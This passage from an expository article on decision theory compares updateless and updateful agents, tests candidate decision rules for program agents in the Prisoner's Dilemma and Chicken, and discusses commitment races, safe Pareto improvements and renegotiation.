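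Unlike UDT agents, these agents update on what they observe. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that has seen the coin land heads rules out every universe in which it landed tails, so it refuses to pay. One participant in the forum discussion therefore called the theory "updateful" and considered it a rigorous form of evidential decision theory rather than a close relative of UDT.

Updating can also prevent cooperation between copies. Suppose a coin decides which of two copies moves first in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second sees the first one's move before choosing. The second copy's choice is then no longer evidence about that move, and defecting gives it 1 more whichever move it saw, so it defects. The first copy can predict this, so it defects too, and both get 0.

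A UDT agent would choose a policy before knowing its role. Its policy could be to cooperate when it moves first and copy the other player's move when it moves second. Both copies would then cooperate and each get a payoff of 1.

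## The missing decision rule: what should an FDT agent compute?

A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best from its starting beliefs. This is straightforward against an exact copy, because the copy will adopt the same policy. Against anyone else, the agent also has to work out how its policy will affect what the other player does. Diffractor's 2018 work on cooperative oracles left open the rule for doing this.

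Best-responders use the same rule in every game, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility while holding everyone else's behaviour fixed. Diffractor wanted an equally general rule that makes an agent with a cooperative oracle behave as FDT should. Opponents should gain nothing by exploiting such an agent, and should have good reason to aim for a Pareto optimal outcome.

### Four tests

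Diffractor's remarks on the Prisoner's Dilemma suggest four tests for a candidate rule:

- It cooperates with a copy of itself.
- It doesn't reward Undercutter, which cooperates 1 percentage point less often than the agent. Undercutter could get 1 by cooperating fully, so it should end up with less than 1.
- It defects against CooperateBot.
- It cooperates 90% of the time with an opponent that cooperates 10 percentage points more often than the agent does, up to a maximum of 100%.

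We will call the last opponent Giver. If the agent cooperates with probability p ≤ 0.9, its payoff is 2(p + 0.1) − p = p + 0.2, which rises to 1.1 at p = 0.9. Above 0.9, Giver is already certain to cooperate, so further cooperation only lowers the agent's payoff.

The table shows how two familiar agents do with a cooperative oracle, listing the agent's payoff before its opponent's.

| Opponent | What the test requires | Exact matcher | Best-responder |
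|---|---|---|---|
| A copy | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Undercutter | less than 1 for Undercutter | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| CooperateBot | 2, −1 | 1, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Giver | 1.1, 0.8 | 1, 1 | 0.2, −0.1 |

The exact matcher fails against CooperateBot and Giver because it never takes advantage of generosity. The best-responder fails against its copy and does badly against Giver. It treats Giver's behaviour as fixed, so it defects, and Giver then cooperates only 10% of the time.

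Diffractor thought it looked suboptimal for the exact matcher and Undercutter to defect against each other, but worried that tolerating even mild exploitation would encourage more. Oesterheld said on AXRP in 2026 that it was still unclear how much to punish an opponent who defects 5% more often.

The rule also can't depend only on how likely the opponent is to cooperate. To pass the tests, the agent must cooperate with probability 1 against the copy, 0 against CooperateBot and 0.9 against Giver, even though all three would then cooperate for certain. So the agent has to consider how the opponent's behaviour would change if its own did.

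### Chicken

Diffractor also considered Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. The results Diffractor gives imply these payoffs:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who swerves always gets 2. A driver who goes straight gets 3s on average, where s is the probability that the other driver swerves. The two are equal when s = 2/3, so there is an equilibrium in which each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and gets 2 on average. In the other two equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight.

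If both drivers swerve with the same probability s, each averages

2s + 3s(1 − s) = 5s − 3s².

Each driver's expected payoff is highest at s = 5/6, where it is 25/12, or about 2.08. Best-responders can't reach this outcome, because a driver who goes straight against one who swerves 5/6 of the time gets 2.5.

Diffractor's agent reaches it by matching the other driver's probability of swerving, unless that probability is above 5/6, when it goes straight. Two copies can share any swerving probability s from 0 to 5/6. At s = 0 they always crash, but their payoffs rise with s throughout this range, so a cooperative oracle selects 5/6.

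The agent goes straight against a driver who always goes straight, so nobody gains by throwing away their steering wheel. It also goes straight against one who always swerves, and gets 3. Against a best-responder, both drivers randomize at some fixed points, but there the best-responder gets only 2 and the agent gets less than 3. A cooperative oracle therefore selects the outcome in which the agent goes straight and the best-responder swerves.

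However, this strategy works only because Diffractor designed it for this game. The threshold of 5/6 comes from the payoffs. If the payoff for going straight past a swerving driver were 4 instead of 3, the best shared probability would be 3/4. Diffractor also had to recognize that going straight is the aggressive move and that matching it is a suitable response. A general rule would have to derive all of this from the payoffs. Ideally, it would also find that two drivers who can see the same coin toss do better still, averaging 2.5 each, by letting it decide who swerves.

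### Planning around the opponent's response

One candidate rule is to look at how the opponent responds to each possible action, then take the action with the best result given that response. An agent that does this (a *planner*) defects against CooperateBot and cooperates 90% of the time with Giver, as the tests require.

It fails against Undercutter. If the planner cooperates with probability p, it gets 2(p − 0.01) − p = p − 0.02, so it cooperates fully and gets 0.98. Undercutter gets 1.01, which is more than it would get by cooperating fully.

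The planner's result against a copy of itself is undefined, because each would need to know the other's response before choosing its own. In Chicken, a planner beats a best-responder by going straight, since it knows the best-responder will swerve. But if two planners each treat the other as a best-responder, both go straight and crash.

Diffractor returned to these problems in 2021 in *Confusions re: Higher-Level Game Theory*, which arranges strategies in levels. At the lowest level, a player just acts. One level up, it reacts to what the other player does, and above that, it plans around the other's reactions. At a still higher level, it chooses how it will react in order to influence a planner. For example, a planner has good reason to cooperate with a player that exactly matches its action.

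A player one level above its opponent has the advantage, but the hierarchy does not settle the case of two players at the same level. If each tries to find the other's level and go one higher, neither ever finishes. Diffractor places UDT among the agents that choose a policy for an environment that reacts to it. This again assumes that the agent is a level above that environment. *My take on higher-order game theory* (2021) describes a similar ladder and concludes that beyond second-order thinking, Chicken becomes a race to commit.

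Kosoy's *metathreat hierarchy* treats the players as equals. At each level, the players' strategies define a random process over pairs of strategies one level down. The players draw a pair from the long-run distribution of that process, and repeat until they reach actions. This also works with more than two players, but they all need to see the same random numbers. Diffractor noted that little else was known about the hierarchy.

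### Choosing a program from a prior

UDT suggests another general rule. The agent can treat its whole program as a policy and choose the one with the highest expected payoff against the opponents it might face:

choose π to maximize Σ_o P(o) · U(π, o).

Here π is the agent's program, o is an opponent's program, P(o) is its prior probability, and U(π, o) is the agent's payoff when the two play each other. An agent with enough computing power and a suitable oracle could evaluate this for any game, so the rule is as general as best response. But its recommendation depends heavily on the prior.

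For example, suppose the agent faces an opponent that cooperates with probability q. If the agent cooperates with probability p, the opponent gets 2p − q. This is less than 1 whenever p is below (1 + q)/2, so the agent can make undercutting unprofitable without lowering its own probability of cooperating all the way to q.

Against Undercutter, p only has to be slightly below 0.99. The agent then gets almost 0.97, compared with 0.98 for cooperating fully. If the opponent instead cooperates fully because it sees that undercutting wouldn't benefit it, the agent gets 1 instead of 0.98. Deterrence therefore loses the agent about 0.01 against opponents who undercut regardless and gains it 0.02 against those it deters. It is worthwhile only if it deters more than a third of potential undercutters, so whether a UDT agent passes this test depends on its prior.

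Two agents that follow the rule can also do badly together. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* gives an example in which two players can meet only if their programs choose the same time slot. Slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 is worth 1 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 has submitted one of two programs. With probability c, the program chooses slot 1 if player 1's program is exactly "always slot 1", and slot 2 otherwise. With probability 1 − c, it always chooses slot 2. Player 1 gets 3c on average by submitting "always slot 1" and 1 for certain by submitting "always slot 2", so it submits "always slot 1" if c is above one third. If player 2 has similar beliefs about player 1, it submits "always slot 2". The players then choose different slots and both get 0, although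 each submitted the best program according to its beliefs.

### The race to commit first

Neither player can give way once the two programs are fixed, but a player who expects the other to give way has reason to fix its program as early as possible. Kokotajlo described this problem in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). In Chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets 3 against anyone who responds by swerving. The race is between agents who choose only by expected consequences, because such agents give in to commitments they learn about and will exploit others who give in.

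An agent is at a disadvantage if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment comes first by the clock. It therefore has reason to commit before thinking much about its opponent, although both agents would benefit from thinking longer. As Kokotajlo points out, becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent that rushes to become updateless may be stuck with the prior it had before thinking carefully.

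Sensible commitments can also clash. Suppose two agents each commit to punishing anyone who demands more than a fair share. One defines a fair share by the Nash bargaining solution, and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, under which both players get the same fraction of the largest gain they could each hope for. When they meet, each may consider the other's demand excessive and punish it.

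One response is to refuse probabilistically, as in the Ultimatum Game. If 25/12 each is the fair result in Chicken, an agent facing a driver committed to going straight can swerve with probability slightly below 25/36, or about 69%. The committed driver then averages slightly less than 25/12, so it gains nothing by committing. The agent averages about 1.39, whereas Diffractor's agent would always crash and get 0.

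As in that game, the refusals come too late to deter a player who has already committed. A player who expects most opponents to give in may also avoid revising its prior, for fear of losing bargaining power. If such a player commits, the two crash about 31% of the time.

Agents could also let later insights change their prior. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) considers agents that commit before they have thought of every possibility. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it adds it to its prior and reconsiders its plan. This helps with commitments made in ignorance, but two agents that have thought of the same possibilities can still give them very different weights.

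Another option is to make commitments conditional on what the other player has committed to. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda considers two agents that each commit to demanding 60% of a resource before seeing the other's commitment. Each could instead promise to drop its demand if their demands conflict. But an opponent that expects this has reason to demand more and wait for the agent to back down, so the agent may still prefer an unconditional commitment.

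### Making disagreement less costly

*Safe Pareto improvements* reduce the harm from such clashes without settling who is right. They change how the players bargain so that everyone does at least as well as before, whatever strategies they started with. For example, two sides that disagree about how to divide territory fairly could hold a lottery instead of fighting a war, with each side's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war.

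Renegotiating when demands conflict, as Macé and colleagues proposed, can have the same effect. Each player starts with a default program and adds the following steps:

1. If the other player's program doesn't renegotiate, use the default program.
2. If it does, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
3. If that outcome is inefficient and both players propose the same improvement, carry it out. Otherwise, do what the default programs would have done.

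In the scheduling example, the defaults would make the players miss each other. If both propose slot 3 as the alternative, they meet and each gets 1 instead of 0.

Other methods rely on *token games*, in which players announce moves that have no consequences of their own. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies players who commit to real actions that depend on the announcements. If the token game has the same strategic structure as the original and each outcome is at least as good for both players as its counterpart in the original, the players should expect to play the two games in the same way. They can then agree to the change even if they disagree about how either game would turn out. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) also lets players destroy utility, transfer it to each other or exchange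 it with an outside party.

Such improvements aren't always available. In the version of Chicken used here, a token game can't improve on the outcomes worth 3 and 2, because any gain for one driver would leave the other worse off. If the two games may differ only in the scale of each player's payoffs, keeping those two values unchanged keeps all the others unchanged, so the crash is still worth 0.

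Renegotiation can replace the crash with an outcome in which both drivers swerve and get 2 each. But a driver who goes straight then gets at least 2, so both drivers have reason to do it. If they do, they renegotiate and each gets 2, less than the 25/12 that Diffractor's agents achieve. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda warns that agents may demand more when they expect renegotiation to protect them. It suggests that other agents might agree to renegotiate only if doing so doesn't encourage higher demands, but how to state this condition precisely is an open question. Even with a precise condition, renegotiation would still need a rule for choosing the default programs it starts from.

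### Looking for a nice opponent

*A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 forum post, tries a more direct rule, which is to cooperate with *nice* programs and defect against all others. A program is nice if it won't exploit an opponent that it believes will cooperate. An agent that follows the rule is itself nice, so two of them should cooperate. The difficulty is recognizing niceness without an endless chain of simulations.

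The first version simulates the opponent playing against CooperateBot, and cooperates if the opponent does. An opponent can defeat this test by running the program it faces with no input, then cooperating if that program returns a move and defecting if it produces an error. CooperateBot ignores its input and returns a move, so the opponent cooperates with it. The first version needs an input to simulate, so it produces an error and the opponent defects. In general, an opponent that can see which program it is playing can cooperate in the test and defect in the real game.

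The second version replaces every simulation of the agent in the opponent's code with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program could still defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes, because it defects only if a simulation of the agent defects.

The counterexample is a program that cooperates only if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The edit also replaces the program's simulation of the agent playing DefectBot with "cooperate", so the program appears to cooperate with the agent. But the agent actually defects against DefectBot, so the program defects against the agent. The attempted fix replaces only simulations of how the agent plays against the opponent it is facing. It also requires restricting how programs are written, since an opponent could otherwise hide such simulations by renaming the agent.

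Two problems remain even if the fix works. First, the agent never simulates its opponent directly, so when it inspects a copy of itself there is nothing to replace. It can't show that the copy is nice, and both defect. Second, the agent may correctly judge an opponent to be nice when the opponent can't recognize that the agent is nice. For example, an opponent might simulate the agent for one second and defect if it runs out of time, in which case the agent cooperates and loses 1.

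Unlimited computation would remove the time limit, and proofs can solve the problem with copies. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* (2026) restates Payor's version of FairBot in similar terms. This bot cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent won't *betray* it, where an opponent betrays the bot by defecting even though the bot provably cooperates. But like the original FairBot, it fails the third test by cooperating with CooperateBot. The rule based on niceness fails in the same way, since CooperateBot is certainly nice.

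### Could one rule pass every test?

The four tests are consistent with each other, since a program could pass them all by recognizing each opponent from its code and looking up the right response. But this method would not help against a fifth opponent. It is hard to find a general rule that produces the same responses, and harder still when opponents can check how the agent treats others.

Suppose some opponents cooperate only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. An agent that defects against CooperateBot gains 1 each time they meet, but loses 1 each time it meets one of these opponents and both defect. Passing the third test therefore raises its average payoff only if it meets CooperateBot more often than it meets these opponents. Similarly, an agent that passes the fourth test does to Giver what Undercutter does to it. The agent gains only 0.1 by this and could lose much more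 against opponents that punish such behaviour.

Because of opponents like TrollBot, no rule can do best against everyone, so a rule has to be judged against either a prior over opponents or a limited class of them. Oesterheld told AXRP that most people would at least require the result to depend on what an agent does rather than on which decision theory it uses, but he thought this probably wasn't enough. He also noted that researchers usually leave robustness as an intuitive idea without a formal definition. Until someone defines which opponents count, no one can prove that a rule passes the tests in general.

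By 2021, Diffractor had also become much more pessimistic about cooperative oracles. A cooperative oracle attaches a utility function to every program, but the program's strategy need not have anything to do with that function. DefectBot, for example, would defect whatever utility function its designer had written down. A general decision rule would connect strategy to utility for the agents that follow it, but the oracle would still have to give weight to the utility functions attached to programs that don't follow the rule.
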